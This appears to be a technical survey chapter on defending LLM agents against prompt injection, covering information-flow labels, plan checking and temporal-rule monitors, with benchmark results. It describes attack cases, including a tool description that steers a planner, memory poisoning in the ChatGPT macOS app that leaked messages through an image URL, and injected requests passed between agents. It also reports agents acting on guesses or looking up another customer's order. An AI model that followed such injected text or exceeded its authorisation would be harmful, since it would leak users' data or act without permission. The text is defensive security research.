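The next table shows the percentage of tasks completed when nobody attacked. The last column is the simple average of the four environments.

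| Model, planner and checks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| GPT-4o, basic, checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o, FIDES, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 |
| GPT-4o, FIDES, checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |
| o1, basic, no checks | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 | 84.0 |
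| o1, basic, checks | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 | 44.4 |
| o1, FIDES, no checks | 77.5 | 75.0 | 78.8 | 79.0 | 77.6 |
| o1, FIDES, checks | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 | 60.8 |

With checks on, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner when using GPT-4o, and 16 points more when using o1. But o1 with FIDES and checks still completed 23 points fewer than o1 with no protection. The basic planner did better than FIDES in the travel environment, where the policies let many tools run in an untrusted context as long as no private data leaked. Hiding data in variables helped little there, and GPT-4o often misused the variables.

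Most of the failures with GPT-4o were intended by design, including the banking tasks in which the agent had to follow instructions in a file. In others, the model made an unnecessary tool call that tainted its context, or confused the names of variables. The agent also succeeded at some tasks by luck. In one, it was supposed to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. It could see the trusted amounts but not the descriptions, decided that a large payment looked suspicious, and changed the password without opening any of the hidden data.

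The experiment did not test limited answers. The team left out constrained decoding because most AgentDojo tasks did not need it, so the results do not show how well the five-step calendar plan works in practice.

### Checking the whole plan before it runs

FIDES and CaMeL both trust the descriptions of their tools. In *ACE*, Li, Mallick and colleagues show how a third party who writes a description can exploit that trust. In their example, a user has installed two apps that calculate taxi fares, MetroHail and QuickRide. QuickRide's description contains an instruction to leave MetroHail out of the plan. The planner follows it before either app has run, so the user sees only QuickRide's price.

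ACE, their system, prevents this by planning in three phases:

1. **Abstract plan.** A model reads only the user's request. It invents the apps that it would need, such as one that loads a document and one that summarises text, and writes a program that uses them.
2. **Concrete plan.** Another model matches each invented app with installed ones. It judges every pair separately, so QuickRide's description cannot affect the decision about MetroHail. ACE then analyses the completed program and rejects it if private data could reach an app that must not receive it.
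3. **Execution.** ACE runs the program with each app in isolation and gives each app only the data it needs.

The plans use a restricted form of Python, without `break` statements or mutable data structures, to keep the analysis in the second phase manageable. ACE stopped every attack in two indirect prompt injection benchmarks, InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench, and completed over 80% of the tasks in a LangChain tool-use test. It handles one request at a time and does not carry results over to the next.

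An agent that does remember results gives attackers another opportunity. *SPA* describes a user who asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and keep the details, and on Tuesday to pay it. If the stored invoice returns to the planner's context, an instruction hidden in it can take effect on Tuesday. Even without such an instruction, the invoice may contain the attacker's account number.

SPA's planner runs once per request and never receives the contents of stored results. For each earlier result, it receives only the format, the request that produced it, and two notes it wrote while planning, on why it needed the step and what the result would represent. From these, it writes a complete plan using six kinds of step, including branches and loops. A checker tracks the labels through the plan, and the request fails if it finds a violation. The planner can't try again, because repeated feedback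 could turn an unsafe plan into one that passes. When an accepted plan retrieves a stored result, the result keeps its original label.

The SPA team tested it on AgentDojo with a small model, gpt-5.4-nano. Without label checks, only 4 of the 949 attacks succeeded, all in one banking task, so planning in advance had already stopped nearly all the attacks in this benchmark. Turning the checks on stopped the remaining four but reduced utility without attacks from 53.0% to 29.0%.

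That comparison understates the value of the checks, because AgentDojo rarely tests the attacks they are meant to stop, such as a false account number on an otherwise normal invoice. The checker rejected about 53% of the plans, partly because, when a tool requires trusted input, a single untrusted argument is enough to reject the whole plan, even if it is only the text of a message. SPA's developers suggest setting separate requirements for each argument as one way to recover some of the tasks lost to these rejections.

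They also extended AgentDojo with tasks that span several requests. With the checks on, later plans retrieved the right earlier result in 89.9% of the cases where the agent had stored one. Attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time with the checks and 0.3% without them. The attacks were not designed to lie dormant in memory, however, so they tested that danger only weakly.

SPA can also plan with invented tools, as ACE does. In this mode, about 75% of the runs failed because the system could not match those tools to the ones AgentDojo provides, and utility without label checks was 14.1%. ACE did better, but on a different benchmark and with different models. The gap still suggests that planning without a list of tools works only when it is easy to guess what the tools do.

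### A shell that reads files out of sight

Programming agents do much of their work through a shell, where one command can start many programs. These programs can read files and contact servers without any of the data entering the planner's context. Suppose a downloaded paper contains instructions to install a comparison tool and run it on the user's confidential design document. The command contains only the file's name, but the tool can read the document and send it to an attacker. The label on the planner's context does not reflect the document's confidentiality, because the planner has never read it.

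The separate shell label in *Flowsh* covers such hidden reads. It starts as the label of the planner's context and can tighten with each file the command opens and each server it contacts. The command writes its file changes to a temporary layer. When the command finishes, Flowsh checks the changes against the policy and either applies them or asks the user to approve them all together. A network request cannot be undone, so Flowsh checks each one before sending it. If the policy blocks a request, the agent can ask the user for permission and try again.

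The developers tested Flowsh with the model GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office and programming tasks of their own and on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 shell tasks. They compared it with a permissive sandbox that required approval for any call it could not verify as safe, and with a simpler label system that required approval for every shell command. The tests used an ideal approver that refused every call influenced by an attack and allowed all others.

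| System | Own tasks completed | Approvals per completed task | Terminal-Bench completed | Approvals per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 77.5% | 9.7 |
| Simple labels | 60.8% | 1.8 | 67.8% | 9.4 |
| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 67.8% | 0.4 |

Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals than the sandbox on the first set and 22.5 times fewer on Terminal-Bench. Its lower score on Terminal-Bench came partly from tasks that need a server or another program to keep running, because when a command ends, Flowsh stops everything that command started.

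In a separate test, nobody was available to approve anything, and the developers assumed that once an attacker's text reached the model, the attacker chose its output. Flowsh stopped all 40 attacks that reached the model, while all 51 succeeded in the permissive sandbox. But Flowsh completed only 58.8% of the developers' own tasks in this setting. It finished every run that involved only trusted data or only public data, but just 6 of the 27 that combined untrusted data with confidential data. For such tasks, Flowsh still depends on a person to make the right decision, and its developers have not tested whether the information it shows helps people do so.

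### When one agent instructs another

In many systems, one agent calls others as tools. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that protecting each agent with CaMeL does not protect the whole system.

In their demonstration, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to go to Julie on Slack. An orchestrating agent gets the data from a database agent, has its quarantined model summarise it, and passes the summary to a notification agent. The database contains an injected request to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents handle this text correctly, as a variable that their planners never read. But the orchestrator then writes an instruction like "Send this summary to Julie via Slack", followed by the text of the summary. The notification agent treats its instructions as trusted, so its planner reads the injected request and adds the email to its plan.

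The team proved that no hierarchy of two or more such agents can guarantee control-flow integrity if any of its tools returns untrusted data. The proof assumes that a user can ask an agent to use the result of one call in the next. Under that assumption, there is always at least one request that leads one agent to put untrusted data into another's instructions.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each call between agents into a `message`, which contains instructions for the receiving planner to read, and `variables`, which contain data that the planner can pass to tools but cannot see. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output, and the variables keep their records of origin when they move between agents.

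The team tested this on AgentDojo tasks divided among several agents, with 949 attack cases for each of five models. On average, 12.9% of the attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% succeeded when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none succeeded with multi-CaMeL. Results without CaMeL differed widely between models, with 36.1% of attacks succeeding against GPT-4.1 and none against GPT-5.5. The researchers caution that stronger, adaptive attacks might still have worked on GPT-5.5.

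Most of the drop in task completion came from CaMeL itself. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks for several agents, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two. Sometimes an agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for a different machine or dates. The orchestrator then used that data without detecting the mismatch, because it had written its program before seeing the agent's answer.

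Multi-CaMeL's guarantee covers agents arranged in a tree, where only one other agent can call each agent. It also relies on an interpreter that can miss an indirect dependency, for example when an untrusted condition decides whether the program changes a variable. All the tests ran without policies on the values in tool calls, so an attacker who edited the meeting notes could still have chosen which document Bob received.

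## What information flow control proves about an agent, and what it does not

An outsider can learn a secret from what an agent does, even if the agent never sends the secret itself. A label system's guarantee therefore depends on how it defines a leak. The two definitions that matter for agents are noninterference, which counts any effect of a secret that an outsider can observe, and explicit secrecy, which counts only direct copying.

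### Noninterference

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced noninterference in 1982. One party does not interfere with another if nothing the first party does can affect what the second later sees. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, turns this into a test. Let α be the sequence of everything that all the parties did, and delete from it every action by parties who must not influence an observer *v*. Then let *v* perform an action *a* and look at the result. The system is secure if the deletion never makes a difference:

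output(run(s₀, α), a) = output(run(s₀, purge(α, v)), a).

Here s₀ is the starting state, "run" gives the state after a sequence of actions, and "purge" makes the deletions. If the calendar agent's user adds a medical appointment that must not affect Bob, everything Bob can look up must be the same as if she had never added it.

Noninterference is simpler to define for a program that starts from a database with public and private entries. It requires the program to produce the same visible output for any two databases d₁ and d₂ that have the same public entries, written d₁ ≈ d₂.

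### Explicit secrecy

Suppose Bob invites the user to lunch at noon, and she tells her agent to accept if she is free. The agent's plan might be:

```
busy = private_calendar_has_event("noon")
if busy: decline(lunch)
else:    accept(lunch)
```

Both calls have the same argument, the invitation Bob wrote. The agent copies nothing from the private calendar, but Bob learns whether the user is busy at noon. This is an implicit flow, because the agent's choice of action reveals the information. A message containing the appointment's title would be an explicit flow.

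Taint tracking usually follows only explicit flows. Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues, in *Explicit Secrecy*, set out to define exactly what this practice guarantees. They take a run of the program, keep the steps that change or output data, and ignore the decisions that led to those steps. The remaining steps define a function *g* from databases to results. Leaving out some detail, a program has explicit secrecy if every such *g* satisfies

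d₁ ≈ d₂ implies g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂).

In the lunch example, one run gives the function "decline the invitation" and the other gives "accept the invitation". Each function has the same visible effect whichever database it is applied to, so the plan satisfies explicit secrecy. The plan still violates noninterference, because two databases that differ only in a private entry lead to different replies.

Schoepe and colleagues show that neither explicit secrecy nor noninterference implies the other, although explicit secrecy is often called the weaker property. For example, a program that outputs a secret number if it is zero, and otherwise outputs a constant zero, satisfies noninterference because an observer always sees zero. It fails explicit secrecy because one branch copies the secret to the output. A taint tracker would block that branch even though it is harmless.

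### What the agent loop guarantees

Costa and colleagues adapt explicit secrecy to the labelled agent loop, which requires them to decide which parts of the system count as data and which as control. Schoepe and colleagues leave this choice to whoever applies their definition of explicit secrecy, and point out that the condition is trivially true if everything counts as control.

Costa and colleagues count only the database behind the tools as data, and treat the conversation as part of the control. The formula can therefore hold even when the agent copies a secret. If the agent reads the title of the medical appointment into its conversation and then emails it to Bob, the title is already a fixed argument by the time of the email call, so *g* writes the same title into Bob's mailbox whichever database it starts from.

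The label rules are stricter than this formula. Under these rules, the email's text inherits the conversation's private label, so the confidentiality check blocks the call. The rules also support a more direct guarantee that any call that passes the confidentiality check contains only data its recipients may read. This again follows by induction, because every value starts with a label at least as restrictive as the labels of its sources, and each step of the loop keeps this true. Costa and colleagues prove that *g* correctly describes a run. They also define explicit secrecy for agents, but do not write out a proof that the labelled loop satisfies this definition.

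The loop can also block some implicit flows. With the basic planner, every argument takes the label of the whole conversation, so the monitor would block both replies to Bob if it treats them as sending data. A planner that passes the invitation as a variable keeps the invitation's own label. The two basic policies would then allow either reply if the calendar entries are trusted.

### Is noninterference too strict for agents?

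Costa and colleagues reject noninterference as impractical. They argue that enforcing it would essentially mean forbidding any call with a public effect once the agent has called a tool that may read private data. They cite as precedents TaintDroid, which tracked private data on Android phones, and web browsers, both of which enforce only explicit secrecy.

The argument is convincing for an agent that chooses one call at a time. Once the model has read a secret, every later choice may depend on it, and nobody can tell from the outside which ones do. The argument is weaker for an agent that writes its whole plan in advance. *SPA* would reject the lunch plan if the replies had to be free of private data, because its program-counter label covers the condition of a branch. But it would allow a message with fixed text to Carol after the branch, because the agent sends that message whatever the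 calendar contains.

SPA's results do not show how much this stricter tracking limits what an agent can do. Most of the plans its checker rejected failed because of untrusted arguments, which are explicit flows. The SPA team found that only 9 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks have a condition that controls a later action, so the benchmark gives little evidence about the effect of tracking branches. SPA can also leak information when a tool fails during a run, because SPA then stops and an outsider may notice that a later public action never happened.

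Schoepe and colleagues note that ignoring implicit flows is most dangerous when the code is malicious, because an attacker can then choose which flows to exploit. An agent that follows injected instructions is in much the same position, which is a reason for caution about the precedents. If it can choose among *n* visible calls, each choice can reveal log₂ *n* bits. A sequence of *m* choices can reveal *m* log₂ *n* bits, so enough permitted calls could reveal a whole document.

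The integrity policy reduces this danger. If every visible call requires a trusted context, an attacker's text cannot steer the choice between calls. The remaining implicit flows come from the user's own request, as with the lunch invitation, or from the model's mistakes. Enforcing only the confidentiality policy does not provide this protection.

### What typed answers bound

Another option is to keep the strict definition and allow named exceptions. Rushby studied such policies, in which information may pass from one part of a system to another only through a specific component. One of his examples is an encryption device that must send message headers unencrypted so that the network can route the messages. The policy can require all other traffic to go through the encryption component. Specifying what the header component may let through is a separate problem.

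The typed answers in FIDES can play the same role. Suppose the planner learns about a mailbox only through *k* yes-or-no answers, and everything else it reads stays the same. Two mailboxes that give the same answers then lead to the same choices. There are at most 2ᵏ combinations of answers, so the planner's choices can reveal at most *k* bits about the mailbox. If the answers can take different numbers of values, the bound is the sum of their capacities in bits.

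The bound limits the amount of information, but not its importance. One bit can reveal whether a company will accept a takeover offer. The planner can also base each question on the previous answers, and ten yes-or-no answers can pick out one salary from 1,024 possibilities. The bound also does not cover hidden values that the planner passes to tools without reading them, so those still need their own labels and checks.

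For integrity, the type limits how many different instructions an attacker can get across to the planner. It does not make the answer true.

### The premises

The guarantee rests on several premises, and each fails in its own way.

The labels must be correct. Costa and colleagues inferred an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients. If the sender also shared the email with others, this label is too strict, and the monitor may block a harmless call. A label that is too loose is worse, because the monitor can then approve a leak. Costa and colleagues also suggest that a system might relabel a document as trusted after a classifier finds no injection in it. Protection against an injection in that document then depends on the classifier having detected it.

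A monitor must check every channel through which data can leave the system. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on the ChatGPT app for macOS, in which a malicious document or website planted instructions in the app's long-term memory. In later conversations, the app sent the user's messages to the attacker by loading an invisible image whose web address contained them. A monitor that checks only tool calls could miss this attack, because the app sent the data while displaying an answer. Costa and colleagues check policies just before tool calls and treat answers to the user as harmless, but note that a developer can check answers too.

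*Flowsh* handles this premise by closing the routes it cannot monitor. For instance, it does not support UDP traffic, which its proxy cannot inspect. If it loses part of its record of which files a command opened, it assumes the command may have read every file.

The tool descriptions must be complete. The loop relies on a list of the stored data that each tool may read. If a search tool also reads private notes that are missing from its list, their contents can come back labelled public. A description can also omit an effect. For example, a tool for reading web pages can also send data out, because each request gives the server an address that can contain data. Flowsh's developers cite OpenAI agents that were only supposed to read the web but wrote to a public wiki.

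The formal definition also assumes a deterministic model, which always gives the same output for the same input. Deployed models usually choose their words partly at random. This barely weakens the basic guarantee, because the monitor checks whatever call the model proposes. One can also treat the random draws as fixed in advance and require the property to hold for every possible set of draws. Noninterference needs more care, because a secret can change how likely a reply is without changing which replies are possible. If a secret raises the chance of a certain reply from 1% to 99%, someone who watches several runs can infer the secret.

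Finally, the definition does not cover side channels such as timing and the size of network messages. An agent may take longer when it finds a private record, and an observer may be able to infer from the delay that the record exists. Labels on data do not prevent such leaks, so other parts of the system must protect against them.

### Harms within the policy

Even when every premise holds, an attacker can do damage that the policy allows. Suppose a user asks the agent to summarize three emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. One email tells the model to leave the summary empty. Only the quarantined model reads this instruction, and the planner makes the calls the user wanted, but the colleague receives an empty summary. A developer could require message text to be trusted, but then the agent could never send a summary of outside email. A less restrictive option is to keep the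 "untrusted" label on the text and show it to the reader.

An attacker can also supply a false value of the right type, like the answer that put a false meeting in the calendar. In one of Costa and colleagues' example runs, FIDES books a hotel room in Paris if the quarantined model answers "true" when asked whether the rating is above 4. Someone who can post a review could try to make the model answer "true" for a hotel rated 2.

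An agent can also cause harm without an attacker, by guessing wrong. The password change in the FIDES tests was a lucky guess, and a simpler planner that could never open hidden values made similar guesses. When asked for the price of a New Year's gift, the simpler planner assumed that the only payment on 1 January was for the gift. A wrong guess would also have complied with the policy, because the monitor does not check whether a decision is sensible.

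### Proofs, checked code and failed attacks

Developers may call an agent secure based on a proof about a simplified model of it, machine-checked code, or tests in which attacks failed, and each kind of evidence supports a different conclusion.

A proof about a model covers every possible attack, but only in the system that the model describes. In Costa and colleagues' formal loop, a forbidden call ends the run, but in their AgentDojo tests the planner was notified that the policy had blocked the call, and it could then try something else. This difference may be harmless, but the formal argument does not cover it. Schoepe and colleagues likewise proved their results for the core rules of several taint trackers, not the complete tools. Proofs on paper can also contain errors. Rushby argued that an earlier published theorem about noninterference with exceptions was wrong, and he had a computer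 check his own.

Machine-checked code narrows the gap between the model and the running system. Tether, for example, has a machine-checked policy engine. Machine-checking can show that the code gives the decision the written policy requires for every input it receives, but not that the policy is right, that the labels are correct or that every call reaches the engine.

An attack success rate of zero is a measurement, and its strength depends on the number and variety of the attacks. Suppose each attack independently succeeds with probability *p*. The chance that all *n* attacks fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

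p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With any larger *p*, at least one attack would have succeeded with a probability of more than 95%. Zero successes in *n* independent trials therefore put the true rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is the source of the 2.3% given earlier for 129 browser attacks. The bound is less comforting than it may look. If the true rate is exactly at the bound, the next *n* attacks will include at least one success with 95% probability.

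Attacks in a benchmark are rarely independent. With label checks on, SPA stopped all 949 attacks, but the meaning of this result depends on what one counts:

| What counts as a trial | Number | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every attack run | 949 | 0.3% |
| Runs whose plan was executed | about 350 | 0.9% |
| Different attacker goals | 35 | 8% |
| Attacks that succeeded without label checks | 4 | 53% |

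The second row leaves out runs that ended before any tool ran, usually because the checker had rejected the plan. The attack cannot succeed in such a run, but the user's task doesn't get done either. The third row treats all runs with the same attacker goal as one trial. The last row is the fairest test of the label checks because it covers only the four attacks that succeeded without them, and leaves out the 945 that failed. Even 53% is too favourable to the checks, because all four attacks came from the same banking task.

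Flowsh stopped all 40 attacks that reached the model, which gives an upper bound of about 7% on the attack success rate. But the developers used only 19 different attack cases, running each three times. If repeated runs of a case tend to end the same way, the bound is closer to 15%. The test let the attacker choose the model's output, so the model's own resistance to injection did not contribute to this result, though it could explain a similar result elsewhere.

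Automatic scoring can also make a defence look worse than it is. In SPA's tests with several requests, AgentDojo recorded two successful attacks in runs where the checker had already rejected the plan.

These bounds apply only to attacks like the ones in the test, and attackers who adapt to the defence may succeed far more often. A proof covers even attacks that nobody has thought of, as long as its premises hold. Tests are useful for finding false premises. For example, trying to send data through each command that Claude Code listed as harmless could have revealed the problem with `ping`.

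## Rules about the order of tool calls, and how they are enforced

To enforce a temporal constraint, a monitor needs only the trace so far and the model's proposed call, and it has an exact record of both. It does not have to work out which inputs influenced the model. Rules that require a call are harder to enforce, because the agent may never make it.

### Rules that refusal can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and stop the program before a forbidden one. Such a rule must meet three conditions:

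- Each run complies or fails on its own, whatever happens in other runs.
- If the steps so far break the rule, no later step can repair the run.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet these conditions are safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens. Noninterference is not a safety property, because it compares what an observer sees in different runs.

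One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. A security automaton, a simple machine that processes the program's steps one by one, can express this rule with two states. It starts in the state "no file read" and moves to "file read" at the first read. The second state has no transition for sending a message, so the automaton rejects that step. The monitor runs the automaton alongside the program and has to store only the current state, however long the run is. The rule is a crude way to protect the file's contents because it also blocks messages unrelated to the file.

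"Authenticate first" works the same way. A customer-service agent starts in the state "not authenticated", where the monitor refuses any call that looks up an order. A successful authentication moves the agent to a state where lookups may run. The monitor can enforce this rule completely by refusing calls, because a refused lookup never becomes part of the trace. Schneider's monitors end the program at the first attempted violation, but he notes that a monitor could instead notify the program and let it choose another step. That alternative suits an agent, which can authenticate the customer and try again.

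A monitor cannot enforce a few safety properties. For example, it cannot guarantee that nobody waits more than a set number of seconds for a resource, because time keeps passing after the monitor stops the program. It can enforce the limit if the rule counts program steps instead of seconds.

### Obligations to act later

Suppose the calendar agent must email every attendee after it changes an event, but the rule sets no deadline. If the agent moves a meeting without telling anyone, the trace does not yet break the rule, because the agent could still send the emails. Such requirements are liveness properties, meaning any finite run can be continued in a way that satisfies them. The monitor therefore has no single call it can refuse as the violation.

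Schneider illustrates the problem with a customer who pays for a service. After the payment, a monitor can block every action by the seller except providing the service, but the seller can still choose to do nothing. The calendar agent can likewise stop after moving the meeting.

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies monitors that can also suppress a program's actions or insert new ones. These monitors can hold back a series of actions, report to the program that each one succeeded, and carry them all out once the series is complete. In the calendar example, the monitor would report that the call to `update_event` had succeeded without running it. Once the agent had proposed an email to every attendee, the monitor would move the meeting and send the emails. If the agent stopped early, the meeting would not move and nobody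 would need a notice.

Their results imply that when every run ends, as agent runs do, these monitors can enforce any rule that a computer can check on a finite run, provided that doing nothing complies with the rule. But the result assumes that the monitor can simulate any action, and Ligatti and colleagues point out that it cannot simulate sending an email and then show the program a reply. It also cannot supply the result of a database search that the model needs for its next step without running the search. A calendar update is easier to simulate because the agent expects only a confirmation, but the real update may fail after the monitor has confirmed it.

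A monitor could instead send the missing emails itself, using a template and the meeting's new time. It could also treat finishing as an action that needs permission. "Never finish while a notice is unsent" is a safety property, so the monitor can enforce it by blocking that action. The model may still never write the email, so the developer has to limit the number of attempts and decide what happens when a run reaches the limit.

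### Rules with a trigger and a response

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, give developers a small language for rules that can do more than refuse. Each rule names an event that triggers it, the conditions to check, and the response if all the conditions hold. "Authenticate first" might look like this:

```
rule @authenticate_first
trigger get_order_details
check   !customer_authenticated
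enforce stop
end
```

An AgentSpec rule can trigger when the agent is about to take an action, when its surroundings change, or when its task ends. The rule can then ask the user, have the model reconsider, run a predefined action, or stop the agent. A developer could use these triggers and responses to fulfil an obligation, for example with a rule that checks for unsent notices when the agent tries to finish and sends them.

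AgentSpec's conditions are Python functions. Its grammar has no operators for "before" and "after", so `customer_authenticated` has to search the run's history itself, and the rule fails if the programmer got that search wrong.

Many useful rules need little or no history. One published rule stops a robot from pouring liquid onto anything not on a list of things that may get wet. In tests on ten categories of hazardous tasks, the robot agent completed up to 79% of the tasks in a category without rules of this kind, and none with them. With the rules, the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

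### Putting the order into the language

Agent-C, the system by Kamath and colleagues, has five predicates for stating rules about a whole trace. In the table, P and Q are tools, and φ, φ₁ and φ₂ are conditions.

| Predicate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Before(P, φ₁, Q, φ₂) | Whenever the agent calls P and φ₁ holds, it has already made a call to Q that satisfies φ₂ |
| After(P, φ₁, Q, φ₂) | Whenever the agent calls P and φ₁ holds, it later makes a call to Q that satisfies φ₂ |
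| Seq(P, φ₁, Q, φ₂) | The run contains a call to P that satisfies φ₁ and a later call to Q that satisfies φ₂ |
| Forall(P, φ) | Every call to P satisfies φ |
| Exists(P, φ) | At least one call to P satisfies φ |

A run that never calls P satisfies `Before`, whereas `Seq` requires both calls to happen. Developers can join predicates with "and", "or" and "not". For example, negating `Seq(read_file, True, send_email, True)` gives the rule against sending email after reading a file.

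Combined rules can forbid more than the developer intended. Suppose a refund should come only after a lookup followed by a confirmation. The developer might require a confirmation before every refund and a lookup before every confirmation. These two rules enforce this order, but they also forbid a confirmation without a lookup in runs that don't involve refunds.

Conditions can refer to a call's arguments, the results of earlier calls and the current state of the tools' data. To let conditions check that state, the tools' developers have to supply read-only functions, such as one that returns the owner of an order. A rule cannot make a call depend on results or data that don't exist yet.

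### Looking up an order

One of the shop's rules in τ-bench requires the agent to identify a customer before doing anything for them. Slightly simplified, Agent-C's rule for looking up an order *o* is

Before(get_order_details(o), True, find_user_id_by_email(e), φ),

where φ requires that the search by email found a user, that this user owns *o*, and that *o* exists. Agent-C translates the rule into first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists":

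∀t. [call(t) = get_order_details(o) ⇒ ∃t′ < t. (call(t′) = find_user_id_by_email(e) ∧ φ)].

In one τ-bench task, a customer named Sofia Li wants to return a camera from order #W8855135. Suppose her user ID is `sofia`, she first gives an old email address, and she later asks about someone else's order. The monitor would handle the calls as follows.

| Step | Proposed call | Monitor's decision |
|---|---|---|
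| 1 | Look up #W8855135 | Refuses, because the agent has not searched for the user |
| 2 | Search for the old email address | Allows; the tool finds no user |
| 3 | Look up #W8855135 | Refuses, because the search failed |
| 4 | Search for the current address | Allows; the tool returns `sofia` |
| 5 | Look up #W8855135 | Allows, because `sofia` owns this order |
| 6 | Look up #W7764382 | Refuses, because another customer owns this order |

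A rule about order alone would have allowed steps 3 and 6. In the experiments by Kamath and colleagues, an agent under AgentSpec's rules authenticated a customer correctly and then tried to look up someone else's order. In Sofia's task, an agent with the judge model DynaGuard made the call in step 1 and told her about the order before checking who she was.

The rule still accepts anyone who knows Sofia's email address, because the shop's policy requires nothing more. The rule also depends on Agent-C's assumption that no other process changes the data between the check and the call.

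### Checking that the run can still comply

Before a proposed call runs, Agent-C adds it to the trace. Let ⟦τ⟧ be a formula that describes every step of this extended trace, and ⟦Ψ⟧ the translation of all the rules. The call may run only if

⟦τ⟧ ∧ ⟦Ψ⟧ is satisfiable,

which means that at least one continuation of the run would comply with every rule. It would be too strict to require that all continuations comply, since an agent could nearly always do something forbidden later. Z3, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, performs the test with a time limit of two minutes. If it does not find the formula satisfiable, the call does not run.

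At step 1 of Sofia's example, no later calls can satisfy the rule, because it requires an earlier search. Later calls can still satisfy an `After` rule. For example, an agent that must close every file it opens may open one, because it can close it later.

The test can also detect a dead end before the agent reaches it. Suppose one rule requires the agent to close every file it opens, and another forbids it to close `audit.log`. Neither rule forbids opening `audit.log`, but Agent-C would block the call to open it because the agent would then have to break one of the rules.

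However, an agent may be unable to bring about a compliant continuation even when one exists. Suppose an agent that cancels an order must later issue a refund, and may issue one only after a payment service has returned "approved". Agent-C would allow the cancellation, because the formula leaves the service's future answer open and Z3 can set it to "approved". If the service then declines, the agent cannot issue the required refund.

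*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this uncertainty by modelling a run as a game in which the agent chooses the calls and its environment chooses the results. It computes in advance which calls are unsafe at each point of the game, either because they break a rule immediately or because they make a later violation unavoidable.

### "Directly after"

The temporal rule for the calendar agent requires it to send the emails directly after it changes the meeting. Agent-C cannot express this, because none of its predicates, alone or combined, can refer to the next step. Under an `After` rule, the agent could move the meeting, make twenty unrelated tool calls and then email Bob.

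Kamath and colleagues note that new predicates for the next and previous steps would fill this gap. For an event with one attendee, a "next" rule could translate to

∀t. [call(t) = update_event(e) ⇒ call(t+1) = send_email(attendee(e))].

The solver would then reject any other call at step t+1. An event with several attendees needs several emails in a row, so the rule would have to describe a block of calls. It would also need the list of attendees, which the existing `After` predicate cannot look up because its conditions may use the arguments of the two calls but not the state of the tools' data.

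### From a refused call to an allowed one

Agent-C can intervene while the model is still writing a call. With open-weight models, it works like this:

1. The model writes the name of a tool.
2. It writes the arguments one at a time. If a value has the wrong type, such as text in place of a number, Agent-C deletes that argument and lets the model write it again.
3. Once the call is complete, Agent-C looks up the state that the rules refer to and runs the solver.
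4. If the call complies, the tool runs. Otherwise, Agent-C returns to the point before the tool's name and makes the model choose again, with a penalty on repeating the same violation.
5. After a set number of failures, Agent-C adds an error message to the conversation, and the model continues from there.

Going back in this way requires the probabilities of all possible next tokens, which commercial providers do not reveal. For their models, Agent-C instead discards the whole call and sends the prompt again.

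Backtracking and reprompting enforce the rules equally well, but backtracking discards fewer tokens. In Kamath and colleagues' tests with the small model Qwen3-8B on τ-bench's retail tasks, Agent-C discarded an average of 18 tokens per model call with backtracking and 257 with reprompting. The agent also completed more tasks with backtracking (42.1%) than with reprompting (36.5%).

### What the theorems cover

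The soundness theorem for Agent-C states that if a trace complies with the rules so far and the algorithm returns a tool call, the trace still complies after that call is added. The proof covers every point at which the algorithm can return. The algorithm returns a tool call only after the solver has accepted it. The only exception is an internal call that records an error, which no rule mentions. Adding the tool's result to the trace cannot cause a violation either, because rules may refer only to the results of earlier calls.

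When the model writes text instead of a tool call, Agent-C adds an end marker to the trace and runs the solver again. If an obligation is still open, the formula has no solution, and the run finishes with an error marker. A second theorem guarantees compliance for every run that finishes with the safe marker, but not for runs that finish with an error. For example, if the agent opens a file and stops without closing it, Agent-C records an error, but the file stays open.

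MENTOR refuses to let the agent finish in this situation. Anand and colleagues demonstrate it on a company's rules for booking business trips, which they write in linear temporal logic (LTL), a standard notation for statements about sequences of events. Three of the rules are, slightly simplified:

- **¬book W check_distance:** the agent makes no booking until it has checked the distance. W stands for "weak until", which allows the agent never to check the distance if it never books.
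- **G(short → G ¬flight):** G means "at every later point". Once the agent learns that a route is shorter than 500 km, it may not book a flight for it.
- **F booked:** F means "eventually". The run must include a successful booking.

The system applies the rules to each route separately, so checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago does not permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal. Z3 checks conditions on a tool call's arguments, such as whether the traveller may fly business class.

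The last of the three rules creates a duty that stays open until the booking succeeds. While a duty is open, MENTOR blocks the call that ends the run and suggests a call that would bring the agent closer to fulfilling the duty. It also gives advice when it blocks other calls. For example, an agent that tries to book a train too early receives the rule it broke and the distance check it should make first. MENTOR stops blocking the end of the run once the run reaches a preset number of calls, so a run can still end with a duty open.

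### Agent-C on τ-bench

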